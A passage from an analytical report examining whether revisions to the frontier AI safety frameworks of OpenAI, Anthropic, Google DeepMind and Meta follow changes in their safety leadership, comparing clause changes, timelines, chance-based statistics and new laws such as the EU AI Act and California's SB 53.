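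The October 2024 transfer of the Gemini app team to DeepMind, announced in Google's *The AI opportunity*, is a weaker candidate for having influenced version 2.0. It made DeepMind responsible for a consumer product about four months before that version, and a laboratory with a popular app has more to lose from delayed releases. But commercial pressure would most likely have loosened the release rules, and Google DeepMind tightened them.

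The company's own plans better explain the date of version 2.0. In May 2024 it said it aimed to implement the whole framework by early 2025, and in February 2025 it reported that it had used the framework on Gemini 2.0. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) noted that an international AI summit was due in Paris the following week. The intervals between the four versions were 263, 230 and 207 days, which looks more like regular maintenance than reactions to staff changes.

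A change in the framework's governance wording may reflect an unannounced reorganisation. Version 2.0 named three bodies that could approve Google DeepMind's response to a dangerous model. One of them, the AGI Safety Council, would also check how the company was applying the framework. Version 3.0 refers only to "the appropriate governance function". By 2026 Google was describing an AGI Futures Council, a name that does not appear in version 2.0. Google may have replaced or renamed the older council during 2025 and removed the names to avoid having to edit the framework again, or it may just have wanted to disclose less. Without the names, outsiders have one fewer way to notice the next reorganisation.

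### A new chief, and a safety team outside the lab

Press reports in November 2026 called Kavukcuoglu the chief of Google DeepMind. He runs the lab but does not have Hassabis's old title of chief executive. In messages to staff on 5 August, which Google published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis announced that Kavukcuoglu, then the lab's chief technology officer, would lead it as a senior vice-president reporting to Pichai. Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and said he would continue to advise Kavukcuoglu.

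Pichai said Kavukcuoglu would oversee Gemini model development, frontier AI research, the Gemini app and the teams serving developers, but did not mention safety. The heads of the lab's safety teams presumably now report up to Kavukcuoglu, but neither message says so. Engineers told Nolan that the lab was losing some of its independence from Google. A spokesperson replied that the lab would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

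Hassabis's change of job does not count as a safety leadership change under the rule used here, because he ran the whole laboratory. It could still affect the framework, because Google DeepMind named him among the leaders responsible for version 2.0 and his successor's listed duties are mostly about building models and products.

A clearer change in safety reporting lines followed within weeks. On 27 August, Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Google was moving DeepMind's responsibility team into global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. The team tests models for CBRN risks and studies chatbots' psychological effects on users. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dated the move to early September.

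This transfer does count, because the team tests for dangers that the framework covers. Staff told managers that it would weaken their independence and their view of what the Gemini teams were building. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also described fears that the team would become worse at detecting threats. In April 2024, Google had moved responsible AI teams into DeepMind to bring them closer to the models, which supports the worry that moving this team out would reduce its access.

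One argument for the move is that testers may find it easier to tell the head of Gemini development that a model is too dangerous to release if they don't report to him. But global affairs staff have to defend Google's models to governments and the public, which gives them reasons to prefer reassuring results too. A testing team would be more independent if it reported to neither.

It is unclear whether King moved with the team. She was still DeepMind's vice-president for responsibility in February 2026, when she co-signed an update on Google's responsible AI work (Richardson and King, *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*). The reports about the transfer don't mention Dragan's alignment organisation, which may have stayed where it was.

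Google DeepMind also lost Alex Turner, who resigned that June after more than two years on its safety team. He said the trigger was a contract that let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks. He isn't known to have led a team, and the framework doesn't cover such contracts, so his exit counts as a staff event.

Version 3.1 appeared 110 days before Kavukcuoglu's promotion and more than four months before the responsibility team moved, so neither event can have caused it. Google might have planned the changes by April, but nothing in version 3.1 suggests this. The company has promised to review the framework again by 17 April 2027. If the transfer affects that review, the most likely signs would be weaker rules on CBRN testing or a formal role for the policy staff who now oversee the testers. Global affairs already had some influence, though, because its president, Kent Walker, was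 among the contributors whom Google DeepMind thanked in version 2.0.

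## What happened to Meta's safety teams before and after it published a framework?

Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, published its first safety framework almost 15 months later, and revised the framework in April 2026. Between the two versions, Meta put its AI work under a new laboratory, whose head joined the company after the first version came out. Several prominent people left Meta's AI groups in that time, but none is known to have led work on the dangers the framework covers.

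| Date | Event | How it counts | Days to next version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2023 | News that Meta has broken up its Responsible AI team | Outside the count | 443 |
| 3 February 2025 | Meta publishes the Frontier AI Framework | First edition | 429 |
| 30 May 2025 | Joelle Pineau leaves as head of the research lab FAIR | Outside the count | 313 |
| 31 May 2025 | News that Meta plans to automate most product risk reviews | Outside the count | 312 |
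| 30 June 2025 | Meta forms Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang | Probably an appointment | 282 |
| By 8 July 2025 | Summer Yue joins to work on alignment and safety | Unclear | At least 274 |
| 22 October 2025 | Meta cuts about 600 jobs in the new laboratory | Staff event | 168 |
| End of 2025 | Yann LeCun leaves | Outside the count | About 98 |
| 8 April 2026 | Meta publishes version 2, which gives duties to two named posts | Revision | None known |
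| 25 June 2026 | News that Meta is hiring the founders of Virtue AI | Unclear | None known |
| 2 October 2026 | News that Meta is letting the Virtue AI staff go | Unclear | None known |

### Fairness teams and catastrophic-risk teams

The day after OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman, The Information reported that Meta had broken up its Responsible AI team. Most of the team moved to the group building Meta's generative AI products, and others went to AI infrastructure. The team's job had been to find problems in Meta's systems, such as models trained on too narrow a range of data.

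This is a different job from studying catastrophic risk, and a company can be good at one and neglect the other. A fairness researcher can use real pictures to measure whether a photo-tagging system makes more mistakes with dark-skinned faces. Someone studying biological weapons has very few real attacks to learn from, so they have to infer the danger from tests, such as whether novices do better at a laboratory task with a model's help.

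Meta similarly limits its framework to catastrophic outcomes and leaves gradual or partly repairable harms to its other safety processes.

The 2023 break-up of Meta's team is therefore not comparable to the exits at OpenAI. When OpenAI closed Superalignment, it lost a team that worked on catastrophic risk and was named in its framework. Meta's team mainly did other work, and Meta had no framework at the time. The break-up also doesn't help explain the first edition of Meta's framework, because Meta had promised at an international summit in May 2024 to publish one.

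Meta wrote its first rules on the worst dangers after closing its best-known responsibility team, so a closure doesn't show that a company is about to abandon written safety rules. Publishing a framework doesn't show that a company has a strong safety team either, since Meta's first one named no team or post to carry it out.

### The first framework

Meta (2025) began its *Frontier AI Framework* with outcomes it wanted to prevent, then worked out threat scenarios that could lead to them and listed the abilities a model would need to make each scenario possible. One outcome was the automated takeover of a well-defended corporate network. In the scenario for this outcome, an attacker used AI to carry out every step, from breaking in to stealing company secrets, far more cheaply or quickly than by hiring criminals. One example of an ability the model would need was solving complex hacking challenges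 as well as a professional.

The framework listed three outcomes involving hacking and three involving chemical and biological weapons. Meta included an outcome only if it judged it plausible, catastrophic, impossible with existing tools, and either immediate or irreparable. OpenAI later drew on these criteria when it dropped persuasion from its own framework.

Meta then placed each model in one of three tiers:

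| Tier | What the model could do | What Meta would do |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | "Uniquely enable" a threat scenario, with no way to reduce the risk | Stop development and limit access to a few experts |
| High | Significantly help with a scenario, but not enable it | Withhold the model and reduce the risk to moderate |
| Moderate | Give no significant help | Release it |

Much depended on the word "uniquely", which Meta defined to mean that the scenario would not occur without that particular model. If Meta and a competitor both had models that could guide a small group through making a known weapon, the group could use either one, so on a literal reading neither model would be critical. The competitor's model might also count as an existing tool, in which case the danger would no longer be new. Center for AI Policy's *Meta’s Frontier AI Framework* called the word unclear and objected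 that Meta considered only misuse by people, when experts expected AI agents to become a major trend that year.

Another clause allowed Meta to revise the framework in response to a bad test result. If a model seemed to enable a scenario, Meta would pause development and look for other obstacles between that scenario and the catastrophe. If it found any, it would add them to the framework as new scenarios and test again, and the model could drop from critical to high. This makes some technical sense, because a model that solves one essential step of an attack may still fail at the next. But it also meant that a dangerous model could lead to a framework revision, whoever was in charge of safety.

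Meta may never have had to use that clause. The framework's definitions covered only models that "exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", although its introduction also included models that matched them. Under the narrower definition, a company that stayed slightly behind its competitors would have had no models to assess.

### Who was responsible, and who left

Under the first version of the framework, "a leadership team" approved releases, but Meta didn't disclose who was on the team or who would draft changes to the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any of the people who left in 2025 had a say over it.

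Pineau is the most plausible candidate, because she was running FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research lab, when the framework came out. Fortune (2025) called her the face of Meta's practice of releasing its models for others to use and modify, and reported in April that she had not announced a replacement. Rob Fergus had taken over the lab by August. The first framework included a strong defense of open releases, which matched her views but doesn't show that she wrote it. FAIR did general research, and the framework listed no duties for FAIR's head.

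At the end of May, NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of the reviews that check new features for privacy problems and other harms. Meta said people would still handle new and complicated cases. The reviews mostly concern ordinary products, but NPR's documents showed that Meta was also considering automating reviews of AI safety. The plan has some bearing on catastrophic risk because version 2 of Meta's framework includes a mandatory, company-wide risk review of new launches in its system of accountability. If this is the same process, the plan affected part of that system without changing the framework's text.

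The job cuts in October affected FAIR and the product and infrastructure teams, but not the group that trains Meta's most advanced models. Meta also cut staff who reviewed product risks. LeCun, the company's chief AI scientist, announced in November that he would leave to start his own company. He had led FAIR in its early years and was a prominent sceptic of the idea that current AI could escape human control. The revision that followed his exit added loss of control to the framework, but he isn't known to have had any power over the document.

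### A new laboratory inherits the text

On 30 June 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, put the company's AI projects under Meta Superintelligence Labs. Fortune (2025) reported that he appointed Wang, the former head of the data-labelling company Scale AI, as Meta's first chief AI officer. Meta had published its framework 147 days earlier, before Wang joined, and his laboratory worked under it for another 282 days.

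Wang's appointment probably counts as a safety leadership change. This assumes that he joined the unnamed team that approved releases, which seems very likely because he was the chief AI officer.

In August, Meta divided the laboratory into four teams. Wang led TBD Lab, which trains the main models, and Fergus led FAIR, according to Built In's *Inside Meta Superintelligence Labs*. The other two teams worked on products and infrastructure, so none of the four was a safety team. However, TBPN Digest's *Meta's Super Intelligence Lab talent surge* (2025) had reported in July that Yue, a vice-president of research at Scale AI, had followed Wang to Meta to work on alignment and safety.

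Meta published version 2 of its framework, dated 7 April 2026, on 8 April. The chief AI officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk are now jointly responsible for rating each model before safeguards. Both must also confirm any update to the framework, so the director could, at least on paper, hold up a revision. OpenAI's head of safety cannot do this under the Preparedness Framework. But Meta's director works for the chief AI officer, who also runs the team that trains the models.

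Wang still held his post in July 2026, according to *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (Weiss, 2026). The framework does not name the director. Yue's field makes her an obvious candidate, but her hiring alone doesn't show that she became the director.

### What version 2 changed

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) called the new text "more rigorous", which is true of many but not all of its clauses.

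| Clause | Version 1 | Version 2 | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test for a dangerous model | Uniquely enables a scenario | Substantially contributes to one | Stricter |
| Critical tier | Stop development until Meta has identified adequate safeguards | Continue only with tested safeguards | Mixed |
| High tier | Do not release; reduce the risk to moderate | Release once safeguards reduce the risk to moderate | Clarifying, arguably looser |
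| Access to dangerous models | A few experts or a core research team | "Heightened access controls" | Looser |
| Baseline for new dangers | Existing tools | Existing tools, without general-purpose AI | Stricter |
| Attacks on company networks | Only very well-defended networks | Typically defended networks, if the damage is large | Mixed |
| Loss of control | Not covered | Covered, with tests | Stricter |
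| Changing the scenarios to move a model out of the critical tier | Allowed | Clause removed | Stricter |
| Public reports | General plans to share research and model descriptions | A detailed report for each major release | Stricter |
| Review | No schedule | At least once a year | Stricter |

In its change log, Meta describes the critical tier as moving from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". The change is smaller than these labels suggest, because the old rule also let development resume once Meta had identified adequate safeguards. Meta must now put the safeguards in place and check that they work, but it no longer explicitly promises to pause while it investigates. The new wording is also inconsistent: in one place, Meta requires safeguards to bring the risk down to moderate before development continues, and in another it only requires "acceptable levels".

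The word "uniquely" also remains in part of the critical tier, but a model can now also reach that tier by substantially contributing to a threat scenario while Meta is still developing the model.

The new baseline, which the change log omits, may matter more than either change. Meta now asks whether an outcome would be possible with existing tools other than general-purpose AI. It can therefore no longer discount a danger in its own model because a competitor's model already poses it. OpenAI similarly compares biological risks against a baseline of the tools available in 2021.

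Meta also added numbers to its rules, which makes them easier to check. A model stays in the moderate tier for the two main hacking outcomes if it scores below 75 percent in every category of simple hacking challenges. The score is the chance of solving a challenge at least once in ten attempts. If the challenges were equally hard and the attempts independent, a model that succeeded in 13 percent of single attempts would reach 75 percent, because 1 − 0.87¹⁰ is about 0.75. The rule is cautious, because Meta rates a model that reaches 75 percent in any category as provisionally high and doesn't deploy it until it has passed harder tests.

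For biological weapons, Meta suggests an example standard for models above the moderate tier: at least 80 percent refusals or safe answers on a set of dangerous questions, and at least 40 percent when testers use typical tricks to get around the safeguards. A model could therefore give unsafe answers to 60 percent of the questions in the second test and still meet the standard. Meta says it may raise the figure for more dangerous models, but 40 percent is a low starting point for a model that Meta has already judged could help cause a catastrophe.

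On loss of control, Meta focuses on the risk that it could no longer judge a model's safety before release or monitor the model in use. The first could happen if AI progress outpaces the company's tests. Meta would consider progress to be accelerating substantially if, within 18 months, its model mastered at least two new benchmarks in each of several fields, each within six months of the benchmark's release. This criterion is more concrete than Google DeepMind's "historical rates", but it depends on how hard outsiders make their benchmarks. If they responded to better models by writing much harder benchmarks, Meta's model might never meet the criterion, even if progress were accelerating.

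The framework now covers any model trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, as well as models likely to be more capable in a dangerous field than Meta's existing ones. The second condition matters because Meta's methods have become more efficient. Fortune (2026) reported Meta's claim that Muse Spark, the new laboratory's first major model, matched an earlier one with less than a tenth of the computing power. A model that once needed 10²⁶ operations might now need fewer than 10²⁵, well below the computing threshold.

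Meta has also promised employees a confidential way to report breaches of the framework, with protection from retaliation. However, all reports would go to the chief AI officer, the director and an internal governance team, so if an employee reported the chief AI officer or the director, that person would receive the report.

### Did the new laboratory write the new rules?

Wang's laboratory probably shaped version 2. The clauses on responsibility can't be older than June 2025, because Meta had no chief AI officer before then. Meta also released version 2 with Muse Spark, which the laboratory had spent nine months building. Meta says it tested the model under the updated framework before release, so a working draft must have existed some time before April.

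The evidence that the new leader shaped the rest of the text is weaker. Google DeepMind had added misalignment to its framework more than a year earlier, so Meta could have thought to include loss of control without a new leader. The upcoming release of Muse Spark could also have prompted the revision by itself, since Meta needed rules suited to that model.

Meta's later attempt to strengthen its safety staff didn't last. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) reported on 25 June that Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, three founders of the security start-up Virtue AI, were joining the laboratory with members of their team. Virtue AI made tools for testing AI systems and blocking dangerous behaviour. Song became a vice-president of AI research, according to Hale's *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents* (2026).

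Li and Song were to report to Nat Friedman, another executive at the laboratory, and Koyejo to Fergus. None of the three was to report to the Director of Alignment and Risk, so they may have had little to do with the framework. On 2 October, 99 days after the hiring became public, Meta said it was letting the Virtue AI employees go. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* that Meta blamed clashing working styles and said the laboratory was still focused on safety, alignment and frontier risk. As of early December, no later version of the framework was known, and Meta's next one is due by April 2027.

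## Do revisions follow leadership changes more often than chance would produce?

Four of the 13 framework revisions at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta came within 90 days after a safety leadership change at the same company. If the leadership changes had happened at random times, the expected number would be about 2.6. This small excess is weak evidence of a link, because three of the four revisions count only because they followed one resignation, Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026.

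### The combined record

The table covers the period from each company's first framework to 5 December 2026. It leaves out earlier leadership changes because there was no framework to revise. Closely connected changes share a row. The last column gives the confidence that the leadership change came before the revision was published, though drafting usually began earlier.

| Company | Leadership change | Date | Nearest later revision | Lag in days | Direction | Confidence in order |
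|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sutskever and Leike leave; Superalignment closes | 14–17 May 2024 | Version 2, 15 April 2025 | 333–336 | Mixed | High |
| OpenAI | Mądry leaves Preparedness for a research job | 15–21 July 2024 | Version 2 | 268–274 | Mixed | High |
| OpenAI | Schulman leaves | August 2024 | Version 2 | 227–257 | Mixed | High |
| OpenAI | Brundage leaves; AGI Readiness closes | 25 October 2024 | Version 2 | 172 | Mixed | High |
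| OpenAI | Weng leaves | 15 November 2024 | Version 2 | 151 | Mixed | High |
| OpenAI | Heidecke becomes head of safety systems | Probably 15 November–31 December 2024 | Version 2 | 105–151 | Mixed | High |
| OpenAI | Agarwal takes over the Safety Advisory Group | About mid-February 2025 | Version 2 | About 60 | Mixed | High |
| OpenAI | Quiñonero Candela leaves Preparedness | 21–27 March 2025 | Version 2 | 19–25 | Mixed | High |
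| OpenAI | Scandinaro becomes head of Preparedness | 3 February 2026 | None known | – | – | – |
| OpenAI | Heidecke loses his post; safety moves under research | 10 July 2026 | None known | – | – | – |
| OpenAI | Scandinaro moves to other work | About the end of July 2026 | None known | – | – | – |
| Anthropic | Leike arrives | After 16 May 2024 | 2.0, 15 October 2024 | Up to 152 | Mixed | High |
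| Anthropic | Kaplan replaces McCandlish as Responsible Scaling Officer | 15 October 2024 | 2.1, 31 March 2025 | 167 (0 for version 2.0) | Mixed | High for 2.1, none for 2.0 |
| Anthropic | Sharma leaves | 9 February 2026 | 3.0, 24 February 2026 | 15 | Mixed, with a major loosening | High |
| Anthropic | No change in the previous six months | – | 2.2, 14 May 2025 | – | Looser | – |
| Anthropic | No new change after Sharma's exit | – | 3.1, 3.2, 3.3 and 3.4, April–July 2026 | 52, 79, 106 and 149 after Sharma's exit | Clarifying, stricter, mixed, mixed | High |
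| Google DeepMind | No change since the first framework | – | 2.0, 3.0 and 3.1, February 2025–April 2026 | – | Mixed | – |
| Google DeepMind | The responsibility team leaves the laboratory | Early September 2026 | None known | – | – | – |
| Meta | Wang becomes chief AI officer | 30 June 2025 | Version 2, 8 April 2026 | 282 | Mixed | High |

Scandinaro has a second row because, according to Constantin, he is staying at OpenAI but now works on the implications of AI that improves itself. That is a reassignment whether or not OpenAI closed the Preparedness team, which is disputed. It probably happened after 10 July, since Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* noted that OpenAI still had a head of Preparedness when the news about Heidecke came out.

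Thirteen of the 16 leadership changes had no revision in the following 90 days. That count includes Leike's arrival at Anthropic, because he probably joined soon after leaving OpenAI in May 2024. Five of the 13 revisions had no leadership change in the preceding six months.

Only two revisions moved entirely in one direction. Anthropic loosened its rule on insiders in version 2.2, seven months after the nearest leadership change, and strengthened outside review in version 3.2, 79 days after Sharma left. If departures made frameworks looser, one would expect the loosening to have followed a leadership change more closely than the strengthening did. But this comparison depends on how strictly one codes the "mixed" revisions. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* treats version 3.0 as a loosening, and a coder who went by the most important clause would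 probably agree. The same coder might also call OpenAI's version 2 looser, and these two revisions have the shortest lags in the table.

### How often close pairs occur by chance

Suppose leadership changes occur at an average rate of λ per month, regardless of what happens to the framework. If we divide the *w* months before a revision into *n* short intervals, each has a chance of about λ*w*/*n* of containing a change, so the chance that none does is about (1 − λ*w*/*n*)ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches e^(−λ*w*), so the chance of at least one leadership change in those *w* months is 1 − e^(−λ*w*).

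If a company had nine leadership changes in 36 months, λ is 0.25 per month. For a three-month window, λ*w* is 0.75, and the chance that at least one change falls in the window before a revision is about 53 percent. For a six-month window, it is about 78 percent. At a company with only two changes in 36 months, the chance for a three-month window is about 15 percent. A revision soon after a change is therefore unremarkable at the first company and mildly surprising at the second.

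The same calculation with the companies' own counts gives the following results.

| Company | Leadership changes | Days since first framework | Revisions | Chance of a change in the 90 days before a given revision | Chance for 183 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11 | 1,083 | 1 | 60% | 84% |
| Anthropic | 3 | 1,173 | 8 | 21% | 37% |
| Google DeepMind | 1 | 932 | 3 | 9% | 18% |
| Meta | 1 | 670 | 1 | 13% | 24% |

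The number of matches expected by chance is the sum of each company's chance of a match multiplied by its number of revisions. For 90 days, this is 0.599 + 8 × 0.206 + 3 × 0.092 + 0.126, or about 2.6. There were four matches: OpenAI's version 2 and Anthropic's versions 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2. For 183 days, about 4.6 matches are expected by chance, and there were eight.

Eight against 4.6 looks like a real difference, but the formula assumes that leadership changes are spread evenly and independently through time. They aren't.

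### Events that come in bunches

Eight of OpenAI's 11 leadership changes happened between mid-May 2024 and late March 2025, followed by about 316 days with none. Leadership changes often cluster because one exit leads to another, and each reshuffle of the remaining staff adds an appointment. The gaps between OpenAI's changes were so short that a revision on almost any day from 17 May 2024 to about 20 June 2025 would have had a leadership change in the preceding 90 days. OpenAI published version 2 of its framework in that period, so a match was nearly certain and is very little evidence of a link between leadership changes and revisions.

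Bunching can also lower the figure, because eight changes close together have overlapping 90-day windows and so cover fewer days than eight spread out. At OpenAI, about 56 percent of days since the first framework fell within 90 days after a change, slightly below the formula's 60 percent.

Anthropic published five of its eight revisions between February and July 2026. Sharma's resignation preceded all five by less than six months, so one departure accounts for five of the eight matches in the longer window. These five matches are closer to one piece of evidence than to five, because a company that has just rewritten its policy will probably need to fix it, whoever has left.

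The 15-day lag between Sharma's exit and version 3.0 is also less surprising than it looks. If Anthropic's three leadership changes had fallen on random days, the chance that at least one came in the 15 days before version 3.0 would be about 4 percent. But Anthropic had eight revisions, and a departure just before any of them would have attracted the same attention. The chance that at least one leadership change came in the 15 days before any of the eight would be about 28 percent.

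### Shuffling the dates

A permutation test avoids some of these problems. It keeps the revisions on their real dates, moves each company's leadership changes to random days within the same period, and counts the revisions that fall within 90 days after a change. Repeating this thousands of times shows the range of counts that chance can produce. If only 2 or 3 percent of the shuffles had a count at least as high as the real one, chance would be a poor explanation.

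The four companies had so few events that the probability can be calculated directly, without a computer simulation. About 31 percent of all possible arrangements of the departures match at least four revisions, so a result like the real one would occur by chance nearly one time in three. The calculation accounts for the clustering of Anthropic's revisions because it keeps them on their real dates, so a single randomly placed departure can match three of them at once.

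The shuffle scatters leadership changes that actually happened close together. A better version shifts each company's whole sequence of changes forward by a random number of days and moves any that run past the end of the period back to the start. This preserves the gaps between changes. For OpenAI, it produces a match in about 56 percent of cases.

The main weakness of this test is that OpenAI has revised its framework only once. The strongest possible result is one match out of one, and more than half of the shuffles produce it, so no date for version 2 could have given a statistically convincing match in the 90-day window. Using the exact lag instead of a yes-or-no count helps only a little. If the 11 leadership changes were placed at random, there would still be about a 20 percent chance of at least one falling within the 22 days before the revision.

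Even with all 13 revisions, the test has little power to detect a real effect. If each revision had a one-in-five chance of following a recent leadership change by coincidence, roughly the average here, and the revisions were independent, six matches out of 13 would be enough to pass the usual 5 percent standard. If a real influence doubled that chance to two in five, the test would reach six matches only about 43 percent of the time. With only six revisions, it would detect the effect about 18 percent of the time. The failure to beat chance is therefore weak evidence that leadership changes have no effect.

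### Different windows and different rules

The result depends more on what is counted than on the statistical method. The next table compares three inclusion rules. The narrow rule counts only people with a duty under the framework in force. The broad rule counts about 40 departures, arrivals and reorganisations in AI research, safety or ethics, including many that the main rule excludes. The row for major revisions includes only the six versions with whole numbers. In each cell, the first figure is the actual number of revisions with a change in the window, and the figure in brackets is the number expected by chance.

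| What counts | 30 days | 90 days | 183 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule, all 13 revisions | 2 (1.0) | 4 (2.6) | 8 (4.6) |
| Main rule, six major revisions | 2 (0.5) | 2 (1.3) | 3 (2.2) |
| Narrow rule, all 13 revisions | 1 (0.4) | 1 (1.0) | 2 (1.8) |
| Broad rule, all 13 revisions | 2 (2.6) | 6 (6.1) | 11 (9.2) |

Under the broad rule with a six-month window, 11 of 13 revisions followed a personnel change, but chance would produce about nine. Reporting only the 11 would make the evidence that departures lead to revisions look stronger than it is. The narrow rule also shows hardly any excess, because Sharma held no post that Anthropic's policy named.

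The strongest evidence for a link is in the cell for major revisions and a 30-day window, which has two matches where chance would produce an average of about 0.5. Two or more matches would occur by chance about 8 percent of the time. This result deserves less weight than it would if someone had chosen the combination in advance, because it is the most striking of 12 cells.

The narrow rule depends on a framework's wording, so it can miss the person most likely to rewrite the framework. It doesn't count Scandinaro's appointment as OpenAI's head of Preparedness, because version 2 gave that post no formal duties. Yet SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) reported that OpenAI's job advertisement put the head of Preparedness in charge of carrying out the framework.

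An even broader rule that counted any executive's departure would make a match almost unavoidable. Constantin cites a Business Insider count of 12 executives who had left OpenAI by mid-August 2026, or about 1.6 a month. At that rate, a revision would have a 99 percent chance of coming within three months after a departure.

Broadening the definition of a revision also creates more pairs of departures and revisions. Anthropic posted an update to its policy on reporting breaches of the RSP on 24 March 2026, 43 days after Sharma left. But it had released the update internally in February, so staff may have been using the new text before the resignation. Anthropic also removed a completed goal from its safety roadmap on 19 October 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, 41 days after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation. It removed the goal because it had been met, so his resignation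 is not a plausible cause.

First editions cause the same problem. *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (techyes, 2023) relays a report that OpenAI had given up replacing Dave Willner, its head of trust and safety, who left in July 2023, and divided the work among three teams. The article is dated 18 December 2023, the day OpenAI published its first framework. A list that included first editions would therefore show a lag of zero between the reorganization and the framework, even though OpenAI had announced one of the three teams, Preparedness, almost two months earlier.

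### Leadership changes after a revision

If leadership changes lead to revisions, more of them should occur shortly before revisions than shortly after. Comparing the two counts is useful because high turnover overall would raise both.

Under the main rule, four revisions had a leadership change in the preceding 90 days, and none had one in the following 90. Eight had a change in the preceding 183 days, and one had a change in the following 183. In that one case, Google moved DeepMind's responsibility team about four and a half months after version 3.1. The 183-day count after revisions is slightly incomplete, because only 150 days had passed since Anthropic's version 3.4 by 5 December.

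But the four matches in the shorter window come from only two episodes, the reshuffle at OpenAI in early 2025 and Sharma's resignation. If each episode had been equally likely to come before or after the matching revision, both would have come before it one time in four. The comparison also doesn't show whether a departure allowed a revision or a draft of the revision provoked the departure.

The difference is smaller under the broad rule. Six revisions had a personnel change in the preceding 90 days, and three or four had one in the following 90. Alex Turner left Google DeepMind within 74 days after version 3.1, news of Meta's Virtue AI hires came 78 days after its version 2, and Coxon's resignation, which the Associated Press covered, came 62 days after Anthropic's version 3.4. The fourth case is uncertain because Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time between 78 and 108 days after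 version 2.0, which may be outside the 90-day window.

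## What else could explain the revisions?

New laws, more capable models and competition explain most of the 13 framework revisions at least as well as leadership changes do. The laws account for many of the procedural clauses companies added in 2025 and 2026, and models close to a threshold account for many of the edits to thresholds. A summit deadline, company growth and yearly reviews may also have contributed. Some of these factors affect only the frameworks' text, but others could also drive safety leaders out. For example, a decision to release models faster could lead to both a revision and a departure, making the departure look like the cause of the revision.

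### The Paris deadline

On 21 May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made voluntary promises at an AI summit in Seoul. Each would publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in France, according to the text of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents.

Meta published its first framework on 3 February 2025, and Google DeepMind published its second version the next day, the week before the summit in Paris. If each company had picked a day at random from the roughly 260 between the two summits, there would have been about a 1 percent chance of them publishing within a day of each other, so a shared deadline is a far better explanation than coincidence.

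The pledge explains Meta's timing better than Google DeepMind's. The UK government announced that developers would publish frameworks "unless they have already done so", and Google DeepMind had published its framework four days before the pledge. It had also already set a goal of implementing the framework by early 2025. It may have known about the coming pledge when it chose that date, and even without a pledge, the run-up to a summit is a good time to publish a safety policy.

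Meta's wording also suggests that the Seoul pledge influenced its framework. The pledge defined frontier AI as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", and Meta's definitions used the same phrase without "match or". Both companies wrote major new text without a known safety leadership change in the previous six months.

The deadline can't explain much else. Anthropic and OpenAI already had frameworks, and their next revisions came after the summit, on 31 March and 15 April. The pledge left room for loosening, because it let companies change their approach if they published their reasons. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause and published its reasons. But the signatories had also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, and Anthropic's new policy is hard to reconcile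 with that promise.

### Laws that make frameworks binding

| Rules | Dates | Duties concerning the framework | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Assess it yearly, or sooner after a serious incident; record how and why it changed | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
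| California's SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025; in force 1 January 2026 | Publish it, follow it, review it yearly; justify material changes within 30 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Final version signed 27 March 2026; in force 1 January 2027 | Publish it and follow it | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The European code is voluntary, but following it is one way to comply with the binding AI Act. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) lists the fines. New York originally planned penalties ten times as large, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

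OpenAI and Anthropic responded to these laws mainly by writing second documents, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework for California and the EU and Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives one reason for the split. California counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, while Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for far worse outcomes, such as threats to human existence. Counting revisions therefore understates the laws' effect at both companies, because much of the new text is in the second documents.

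Google DeepMind's framework itself shows more direct signs of the law's influence. The code, as published in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires an assessment every 12 months, or sooner if a company has "reasonable grounds" to think its framework's adequacy or its own adherence has been materially undermined. The assessment must cover adequacy and adherence. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework has nearly the same triggers and the same two parts.

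The law may also explain why Google DeepMind began tracking harmful manipulation in September 2025, 51 days after the European duties took effect. California's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention manipulation, so OpenAI probably included manipulation in its governance document because of the European rules. Google DeepMind could have acted for the same reason.

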